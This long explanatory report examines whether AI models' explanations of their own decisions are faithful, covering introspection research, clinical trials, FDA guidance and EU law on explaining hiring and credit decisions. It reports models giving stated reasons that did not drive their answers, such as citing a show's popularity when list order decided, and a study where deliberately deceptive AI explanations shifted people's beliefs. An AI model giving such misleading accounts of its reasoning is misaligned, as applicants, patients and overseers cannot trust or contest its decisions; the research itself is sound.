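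One of the conversations asked for a short story about two television shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The model picked the show in all 30 runs when it was listed first, but in only 4 when it was listed last. The effect is harmless here, but a recruiter who pasted in 14 CVs could get a shortlist that depended on their order, with an explanation about each candidate's strengths.

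The developers of the proprietary models in Mayne and colleagues' study have since released newer ones, and the results from the second half of 2026 come mainly from open models, many of them small. A deployer can't assume that either set of results applies to the model it uses.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

If a model had reliable access to the causes of its answers, which researchers call privileged access, users would have a reason to prefer its explanations to anyone else's guesses. Researchers usually test for this by training two models on the same data about the first model's behaviour, then checking whether the first predicts that behaviour better than the second.

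*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in *Looking Inward* (2024), an early study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did. *Looking Inward* also reports that models struggled to predict their behaviour on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models have privileged access to information about themselves, though their performance does not easily transfer between tasks. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such access when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

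Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that some of the positive results have simpler explanations. In one line of research, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict the labels just as well from the input words alone. In another line of research, researchers altered a model's internal states, and the model often reported that something had happened. Singh and colleagues added prompts that pushed models towards the same ideas without directly altering their internal states. Four open models frequently reported these prompts as tampering too, which suggests that the models were detecting something unusual rather than inspecting themselves.

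*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall evidence as mixed. The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone who has been refused a loan, because even in Mayne and colleagues' favourable results, a model's own explanation beat an outsider's by only two to four points of NSG. That margin is far too small to justify accepting the model's explanation without a check.

### Why people believe them

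A false explanation does more damage if people find it convincing. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 participants. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "Definitely False" to "Definitely True", received feedback from an AI system and could then revise the rating. Some received only a label of true or false, while others also received an explanation. In both groups, some of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

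The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than incorrect labels alone did. Neither participants' trust in AI nor how reflectively they thought reliably predicted how much the deception affected them. But participants found explanations less credible when the reasoning did not logically support the conclusion.

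These explanations were about facts in the world, not about how a model had reached its answer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about self-explanations. But the participants could draw on their own knowledge of the subject and notice bad logic, which gave them some protection that the recipient of a self-explanation lacks. The explanations in the nursing experiment were logical and cited real facts about the candidates, but they had an omission that nobody could find by reading them more carefully.

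Efforts to improve how explanations read can make them less faithful to the model's behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer. When the prompt first told the model to pick out the words that looked like evidence, the explanations involved smaller edits and were closer to those a person would give, but they were less faithful. A deployer that chose its prompt by asking users which explanations they preferred could easily pick one that produces less faithful explanations.

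### What a deployer can tell users

A deployer that has run no tests can truthfully tell users that the model generated the reasons and that nobody has checked whether they affected the answer. It can't claim that they are the reasons for the decision. A high average score from a study doesn't justify that claim either, because the average does not show whether a particular person received a misleading explanation.

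Users can learn more from an explanation if they run some easy checks. The simplest is to compare the explanation with the input. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models choose between possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile, and asked what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact that was supposedly missing. An employer could catch the equivalent mistake, such as a rejection for lacking a degree that is on the CV, without running the model again. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, includes a similar check. The audit tests whether the stated reasons are consistent with the CV, and does not claim to establish what happened inside the model.

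To find out whether a stated reason affected the decision, the deployer has to change the input and run the model again. Rastogi did this by adding the missing fact to the rejected profile. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reasons had some connection with the decisions. The result did not hold in a second group of models. Because irrelevant sentences sometimes changed the choice too, a deployer that skipped this comparison could mistake the effect of any change to the input for proof that the stated reason affected the decision.

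One rerun is rarely enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version 30 times. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 runs. After they renamed two misleading parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once. Their automated system typically runs 5 to 15 such experiments per investigation, which costs $1–2 in total. That is very little compared with what an applicant could lose by being wrongly refused a loan or a job, but investigating every answer would be expensive for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day.

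These tests only require sending queries, so a deployer can run them on a model it rents. Access to the model's internals might not help much yet. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictor models three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity, and none led to better predictions than reading the transcript.

A deployer can also try to make the decision fit the explanation. Luo and colleagues use a second language model to list the facts in the input and delete those the explanation did not cite as reasons. The original model then answers again from what remains. In the nursing example, this would remove gender from both candidates' descriptions. On the questions with planted hints, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations cited rose from about 0.3 to about 0.9. The method depends on the second model finding every relevant fact, and it cannot remove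 an influence that is not a fact in the text, such as the order of the CVs. The new explanation may also cite different facts from the first.

Instructing the model to ignore irrelevant information is less reliable. When Luo and colleagues told models to disregard the user's opinion, the correlation improved only to about 0.5. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the opinion when it still changed the answer.

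Unchecked self-explanations are a more serious problem when the law requires accurate reasons. A US lender that copied one into an adverse action notice would be guessing at the model's reasons, much as Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's employees did. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that current methods cannot meet financial regulators' requirements for language models at all, and want limits on deployment unless the methods improve substantially. A lender can rerun the model many times to answer a narrower question, such as whether a lower credit balance would have changed the decision. But Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and to establish those the lender would have to test both the facts mentioned in the model's explanation and those missing from it.

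## Clinical AI: explanations read by doctors

Hospitals use models to read scans, suggest diagnoses and recommend doses, and a clinician usually makes the final decision. The explanation should help her notice when the model is wrong. Unlike a rejected borrower, she can also check a diagnosis by examining the patient. But she often has no more access to the model than the borrower does. The hospital pays a company to use the model, and she sees one output at a time, so she can't check whether an explanation matches how the model produced its diagnosis. If a false explanation persuades her to accept a wrong diagnosis, the patient may get the wrong treatment.

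### How an explanation could expose an error

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (2025) makes the usual case for explanations, that clinicians who can see how a system reached its recommendation can review it and find hidden errors. The article suggests highlighting the relevant part of a scan and adding a one-sentence reason.

Suppose a model classifies a chest X-ray as probable pneumonia. Staff often used a portable machine for the sickest patients in the training data, so the model learned to rely on the label that this machine prints in the corner of the image. A faithful explanation would highlight the label. The doctor would see that it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs and ignore the prediction.

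An unfaithful explanation might highlight a faint shadow in the right lung that the model did not rely on. A doctor who had been unsure about the shadow would then believe that the model had independently picked it out. She might have been safer with the prediction alone, because she would have remained unsure.

Unfaithful explanations can also do harm when the model is right. If the model had relied on the shadow but the explanation highlighted the label, the doctor might dismiss a correct diagnosis.

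### The 2023 study of biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians cope with a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician received nine vignettes of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, with their symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

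The main comparison uses eight of the vignettes. Two had no model prediction, and clinicians' accuracy on these was 73.0%. Three had predictions from a standard model, and three had predictions from a model that was deliberately and systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see image-based explanations, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model.

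| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Clinicians did worse with the biased model than with no model, and explanations did not undo the harm. Those who saw the biased model with explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw it without them, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the difference could be due to chance. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the loss.

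Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy, not whether the explanations were faithful to the model. The highlighted images may have shown what the biased model relied on, and clinicians may have failed to recognise it as a fault. Or the images may have highlighted something innocuous instead. Better training for clinicians might solve the first problem, but detecting the second would require testing the explanations against the model. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that much work remained to develop tools that explain a model's specific decisions in a way clinicians can understand.

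### Trials with language models and other tools

Doctors may find an argument in words easier to judge than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a model now several generations old, with its mistakes left in. The advice came in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

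The radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI and 7.2 points over the group that saw a single diagnosis.

Some of this gain may have come from better diagnoses rather than better explanations. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The researchers point out that this restriction excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. The reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes.

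They also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4.

| Format | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the list followed most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. Those who read its reasoning followed wrong diagnoses less often, but about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, but the results support this only in comparison with the list. Mistakes in the reasoning also did not put radiologists off a correct diagnosis. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong, depending on the format.

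In this trial, a "wrong" explanation means a medically wrong one. The trial did not test whether GPT-4's explanations were faithful, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can be unfaithful.

Other studies also give mixed results. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The review also found over-reliance in some studies, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighted images raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. Yet the same review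 reports a survey in which 97 clinicians rated highlighted images as easy to understand and trustworthy.

### False explanations, and corrected ones

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, deliberately gave some clinicians false explanations. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai deployed it in December 2022.

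Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with both the recommended dose and an explanation listing the factors behind it. Their average error, measured against the choices of three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation. The overall fall was statistically significant, but neither step was significant by itself. Confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5. Senior clinicians became more confident even though their accuracy barely changed.

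In a further test with ten cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and their effects until the explanations made no medical sense, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it does not show how many doses got worse.

An explanation that makes no medical sense should be fairly easy to notice. A plausible but false one is more dangerous, and the method that He and colleagues used for their real explanations could produce some. They began with a version of Shapley values that also measures the joint effects of pairs of inputs. Three specialists then reviewed the explanations, and the team turned their objections into rules. The final method looks for the explanation that minimises

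mismatch with the model's outputs + λ₁ × (violation of rule 1) + λ₂ × (violation of rule 2) + …

The dosing model did not change. Each λ sets how much a rule counts, and a larger λ lets the explanation move further from the model's behaviour to satisfy that rule.

In one case, staff had cut a patient's pre-lunch insulin from 6 units to 3, and their blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would see this as a reason to give more insulin. This combination was described as lowering the recommended dose in the original explanation, but as raising it in the explanation produced under the new rules.

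The original explanation may have been a bad estimate, in which case the rule improved it. But the model may really have been lowering the dose for a patient who needed more, and then the rule hid an error the doctor should have caught. Running the model with the two readings changed, separately and together, would show which was true.

Specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the final explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%. They compared the items with medical knowledge, so this measures plausibility. He and colleagues also tested which inputs mattered most to the model overall, and the results broadly agreed with their explanations. This is useful evidence about the method, but it can't show whether the explanation for a particular patient was faithful to the model.

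### The FDA's independent-review condition

US law sometimes relies on a doctor's review in place of device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
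2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition however well it explains its results. The exemption matters for tools that work from symptoms, diagnoses and laboratory results.

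The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It is not binding, and developers may meet the law's requirements another way. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended patients, identify its inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. That description should cover the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. The software should also display relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data.

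The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency previously dealt with urgency mainly under the third condition, according to the National Law Review. In its guidance, the FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions.

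Most of this information describes the software in general. The FDA adds that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to their patient. The agency does not ask developers to test whether the explanation matches what the model did.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease by matching a patient's records to practice guidelines. The doctor can read the guidelines and confirm that the patient meets the criteria without querying the software. A post-hoc explanation of a machine-learning model gives her much less to review. If it attributes a drug's high ranking to the patient's age, she can confirm the age but not that it affected the ranking. If age did not affect the ranking, she has not reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

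On the ordinary meaning of the law, an untested post-hoc explanation should therefore not be enough by itself. The FDA's guidance leaves more room for argument. It includes machine learning among the methods a developer might describe. A developer could publish its data and validation studies, add an untested explanation for each patient, and argue that it had followed every recommendation. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but these might show only that doctors understand the explanation, not that it is true.

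The condition also depends on what the developer intends the software to do, not on how often doctors catch its mistakes. If a developer secures the exemption with an untested explanation, the doctor must do the checking, though she may be unable to query the model. She may also share liability with the hospital and the developer.

### Babic and Cohen's objection

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that post-hoc explanations are presented as the actual reasons for a decision but are often something else. The paper focuses on methods that explain a complicated model with a simple stand-in. The stand-in must differ from the model somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere would be the same model.

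Their example is an imaginary law school that admits students based on a test score and a grade average. It uses a small neural network, whose pass mark forms a curve on a graph of scores against grades. The school explains its decisions with a straight line that approximates this curve. The two almost coincide for applicants near the average. But an applicant with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires at least 3.4.

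The school could fit a different line for each applicant, as the popular method LIME does. Babic and Cohen object that two applicants might then receive incompatible rules, and call such explanations "insincere-by-design". This part of their argument is weaker, because two people can truthfully receive different reasons from the same model. A lender, for example, may refuse one applicant mainly for credit use and another for income. An explanation that accurately describes how the model treats cases similar to the applicant's could still be useful.

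*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), an earlier article by Babic and others, made a similar case about medicine. As quoted in HealthExec, it said that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding" and warned that changing a few pixels in an image might produce a contradictory explanation.

Babic and Cohen would prefer developers to use a simple, readable model unless evidence shows that a complicated one would be more suitable. They do not want the law to require this everywhere, because readable models may be less accurate for tasks such as interpreting images, and a ban on complicated ones could hold back innovation. In the law school example, the readable model misclassifies nine of 150 applicants, while the network misclassifies six.

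Babic and Cohen would accept some loss of accuracy where people have a strong claim to know the reasons for a decision. A patient who is refused a transplant, for example, could reasonably ask whether the model used age, smoking or income. They think it may be wise to allow only readable models for allocating organs, so that someone can answer that question.

### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

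The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a decision needs legitimate reasons, but that these need not be the reasons that produced it. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who justifies harsh sentences by citing a lack of remorse, but does so only when the defendant is Black. Each sentence has a legitimate stated reason, but the real reason is race. They add that people can't use a reason to plan ahead if it did not affect the decision.

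The best reply is *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025). It accepts that post-hoc explanations may not reproduce a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still give clinicians a working understanding of the system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The radiology trial gives the accuracy claim some support, since radiologists did better with reasoning that nobody had tested for faithfulness. A doctor can treat an explanation like a colleague's suggestion. If it mentions a shadow on an X-ray, she can look for the shadow and decide whether it suggests pneumonia, whatever the model relied on.

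This works when she uses the explanation as a prompt to look again at the patient. It fails when she uses it to decide how much weight to give the model's prediction. Suppose she thinks that the patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and the explanation convinces her that the model examined the lungs. She knows that models of that kind flag 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. The model's prediction should then raise her estimate to

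(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

But if the model responds only to the portable machine's label, and her hospital uses that machine equally often for patients with and without pneumonia, the prediction is not evidence either way and her estimate should stay at 50%. The shadow is real in both cases, so she cannot find the mistake by looking at it again.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, now argue that people can trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and there are good ethical reasons for using it. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. People trust medicines largely because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Understanding how a model works is also not enough reason to trust it. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent formula for allocating organs that nobody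 should trust because, though otherwise fair, it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car.

A hospital that accepted this argument could remove post-hoc explanations and instead show doctors how often the model is right for patients like theirs. The FDA already recommends something close to this. But average accuracy could be high even if the model contained a rule like the one about sports cars. To find that rule, someone would have to read the model, compare its results for different groups of patients, or run it again with only the car changed.

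## The EU AI Act: the deployer explains, the developer holds the model

An employer that rents software to screen job applications, like a hospital that rents a diagnostic tool, sees only what the software displays, because another company holds the model. Yet under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the employer must explain a rejection to the applicant. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", has duties to the employer but owes the applicant no explanation.

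Suppose the software scores each CV from 0 to 100, and the employer normally rejects anyone who scores below 70. One applicant scores 64, and the software displays "limited project management experience" as the main reason. A recruiter glances at the CV, agrees, and sends a rejection email that gives this reason. The applicant has managed few projects, so she finds the reason plausible.

### What each company has to do

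The Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk, along with credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III. Under Article 13, the developer must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that contain "correct" information and, "where applicable", describe any features that help explain the output. The word "correct" comes closest to requiring faithfulness, but it applies to the instructions, not to each reason the software displays. A developer could correctly write that its software displays a main reason for each score without having tested whether those reasons affect the scores.

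A regulator could argue that software that gives false reasons for its scores isn't transparent enough, because nobody can use a false reason to interpret a score. That reading is sensible, but the Act sets no test for it. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) complained in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the Act gave no concrete thresholds for transparency, and feared that compliance would become a "box-ticking" exercise. The developer of a hiring tool also assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the result.

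Article 26 requires the employer to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the software, monitor how it works and tell applicants about its use. None of this obliges the recruiter to test the displayed reason. The developer could create such a duty by writing a test into the instructions, for example by telling employers to rerun a sample of rejected CVs with the stated weakness corrected. But a developer has little reason to give its customers extra work that might make its product look bad.

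Article 86 entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the employer of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so the recruiter's involvement doesn't defeat the applicant's claim.

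The phrase "clear and meaningful" does not obviously require an explanation to be true. But the CJEU held in CK's case that "meaningful information" must describe the procedure the company actually applied, and the European consumer organisation BEUC wants Article 86 interpreted the same way. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) points out that both laws use the word "meaningful" and serve similar purposes. If BEUC is right, the employer breaches Article 86 when project management experience barely affected the score, but nobody has to find out how much it did.

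It is safer for the employer to explain only what it knows. It could tell the applicant that the software scored her CV at 64, that it normally rejects anyone below 70, and that a recruiter looked at the CV and agreed. This is true and describes the software's role, but it may not cover the "main elements" of the decision because it leaves out why she scored 64.

BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines on Article 86 under which companies would explain decisions without being asked and give reasons for any refusal. People could then use the explanation to complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. This would help applicants who now get no explanation, but not the applicant in this example, because the email gives her no hint that anything is wrong.

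### Standards and dates

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard, regulators presume that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The draft on transparency, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and human oversight. A standard like this could fill the gap in Article 13 by specifying how to test the reasons that software displays. But the presumption doesn't cover Article 86, so the employer couldn't rely on the standard to prove that its email was adequate.

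The EU delayed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were running late. It did so through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

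It is less clear whether the applicant has to wait for Article 86. Before the amendments, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The official text of 27 July marks no change to the article, which is in a different chapter from the duties of developers and deployers, so she may already be able to demand an explanation. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so her right to an explanation may be postponed too.

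If the right does already apply, employers will owe explanations for 16 months before developers have any duty under Article 13 to help them.

### The rule for consumer credit

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers separate rights when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation, a chance to give their point of view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025, and its provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

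| | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The deployer | The lender |
| When the right applies | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with serious effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing |
| What the explanation covers | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision |
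| Express duty to check it against the model | None | None |

"Involves" is a low threshold, because the borrower doesn't have to show that a score decided the outcome. A credit bureau won on that point in Austria in June 2026. But the directive places the duty to explain on the lender, which may never have seen the calculation if it bought the score from a bureau. The GDPR right, as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA, at least lets the borrower go to the bureau.

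The directive also requires lenders to assess people on "relevant and accurate information" about their finances, but this requirement covers the accuracy of the data, not the explanation. The directive is vague about what the explanation must contain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) says it could be anything from a bare statement that the lender used AI to the full set of formulas.

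Górski thinks Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because it excludes cases where other EU law provides the same right. This may be slightly too broad. The exclusion applies only "to the extent that" another law provides the right, so Article 86 could still cover some part of a credit decision that the directive leaves out.

### Checking against the wrong model

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A decision may pass through models, databases and business rules that several companies control. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what it returns, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the service retrieved, the settings, the thresholds or any later processing.

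Even an honest employer can't properly check an explanation without the version of the model that made the decision. Suppose the software rejected the applicant in September, the developer updated the model in October, and she complains in November. If the employer then reruns her CV, changing one thing at a time, it will be testing the updated model, not the one that rejected her.

| CV | Score from the September model | Score from the November model |
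|---|---|---|
| As she sent it | 64 | 65 |
| With more project management experience | 65 | 73 |
| Without a gap in her employment | 74 | 66 |

The employer can run only the November model. When it does, the employer finds that more project management experience would have taken her past 70, and concludes that the email was accurate. But the September model, which rejected her, gave almost no weight to that experience and penalised her for the gap. If she had taken the time off to have a child, the rejection might have been unlawful discrimination, and the employer's check would have helped to conceal it.

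The Act's rules on records do not reliably prevent this. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. But these logs are mainly for detecting risks and monitoring the system, and the Act doesn't list what a hiring tool must record about each applicant. Six months is also short for a legal dispute. The Austrian credit agency that lost in May 2025 had to account for scores it had supplied in 2016 and 2018.

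An employer could close most of the gap through its contract with the developer. The contract would need to cover:

- **Records of each decision.** These should include the CV as the software read it, the model version, the settings and cut-off, the score, the displayed reason and what the recruiter did. If the software uses a language model, they should also include the full prompt and any documents it retrieved.
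- **Old versions.** The developer should announce updates in advance and keep each version in working order for as long as an applicant could bring a claim.
- **Reruns.** The employer should be able to resubmit a past application with any input changed, as many times as it needs to allow for random variation. It should also be free to show the results to the applicant, a regulator or a court.
- **Test results.** The developer should disclose how it tested the displayed reasons, on which model version, and how often they were wrong.
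- **Suppliers.** The developer should obtain the same records and access from any company whose model it builds on.

The Act already requires something like the last term. A developer must have a written agreement with most of its suppliers that gives it the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Act does not require a similar contract between the developer and the employer. A small employer may struggle to get these terms from a large software company. Keeping CVs for years also creates privacy risks.

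Regulators are in a stronger position than the employer because, as Górski notes, market surveillance authorities can obtain a system's source code in some circumstances. But source code from November would not show what the September model did, so regulators also depend on the developer having kept the old version.

### Do current methods meet these duties?

Even with every record in place, the employer would need a method of producing explanations that satisfy the law. Researchers have doubted for some time that such a method exists. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements from several areas of European law and concluded that current methods did not fully meet them, especially on correctness. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) presented legal scholars with explanations from current methods, using a questionnaire and then interviews.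 The study could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. The scholars' views depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights.

According to SmarterArticles' summary of a 2026 review, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most academic attempts to connect the law with explanation methods fail.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, are more hopeful. They read Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful, short and robust, meaning that they change little when the input barely changes. They rated ten methods on these properties using published research. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and they revised all of them. The table shows four of the methods, with scores out of 1 calculated from their ratings and formula.

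| Method | Faithful | Robust | Short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (attributions based on Shapley values) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (a short rule that usually gives the same output) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME (a simple model fitted around one case) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The ratings could help a developer choose a method, but they are averages, so a method with short explanations can score well despite other faults. Anchors ranks second of ten methods because its rules are short, although it does poorly on robustness. SHAP's top score also assumes exact calculations. Lenders that rank reasons by Shapley values can still leave out the factor whose correction would help the applicant most. Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove compliance, and the scores also could not show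 whether a particular email was accurate.

Górski rejects explanations built from weights and formulas as a "regulatory fiction", because they formally satisfy the rules but give consumers nothing they can use. He wants companies to justify their decisions as a court does, by connecting the facts of the case to the relevant law and contract terms. Judges aren't expected to describe their brain activity, but they also can't justify a ruling just by writing that an expert recommended it.

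An applicant could use a justification of this kind. If the employer wrote that the job involved running three projects at once and her CV mentioned none, she could check both claims against the job advertisement and her CV. But the employer could write the same thing even if the software had rejected her for the gap in her employment. Babic and Cohen's example of the biased judge raises the same problem. Górski's proposal therefore works better as an addition to a faithful explanation than as a replacement for one, and his broad reading of the right includes both.

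Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would show that a decision was wrong by the organisation's own standards. They prove that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can reveal a mistake somewhere near the person's case, but cannot show that the person's own decision was mistaken.

Suppose the software rejects someone with 24 months of experience and would have accepted her with 25. She objects that one month can't make someone suitable for the job. If she is right, the software is wrong about one of the two CVs, but its mistake may be accepting the one with 25 months, in which case it was right to reject her. The other methods have similar limits. LIME might show that her score falls as her qualifications improve, which suggests that the model's estimates are wrong for some CVs like hers, but correcting them might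 not change any decision.

This result is about mistaken predictions, but Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds. In Alice's case, a counterfactual that named her gender would have been strong evidence of discrimination, whether or not she would have repaid the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also argues that counterfactuals can better serve people who contest decisions if additional procedures support them. For instance, a rule could require the employer to review both CVs when an applicant points out a pair like the one above.

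Freiesleben and colleagues recommend other kinds of evidence, including disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the developer trains 100 versions of the software that perform about equally well, and 60 reject the applicant while 40 accept her. Whichever decision is right, at least 40 versions are wrong about her, so a version picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. This is a good reason for a recruiter to review her application again, but it does not prove that her rejection was a mistake, because the 40 versions that accept her may be the wrong ones.

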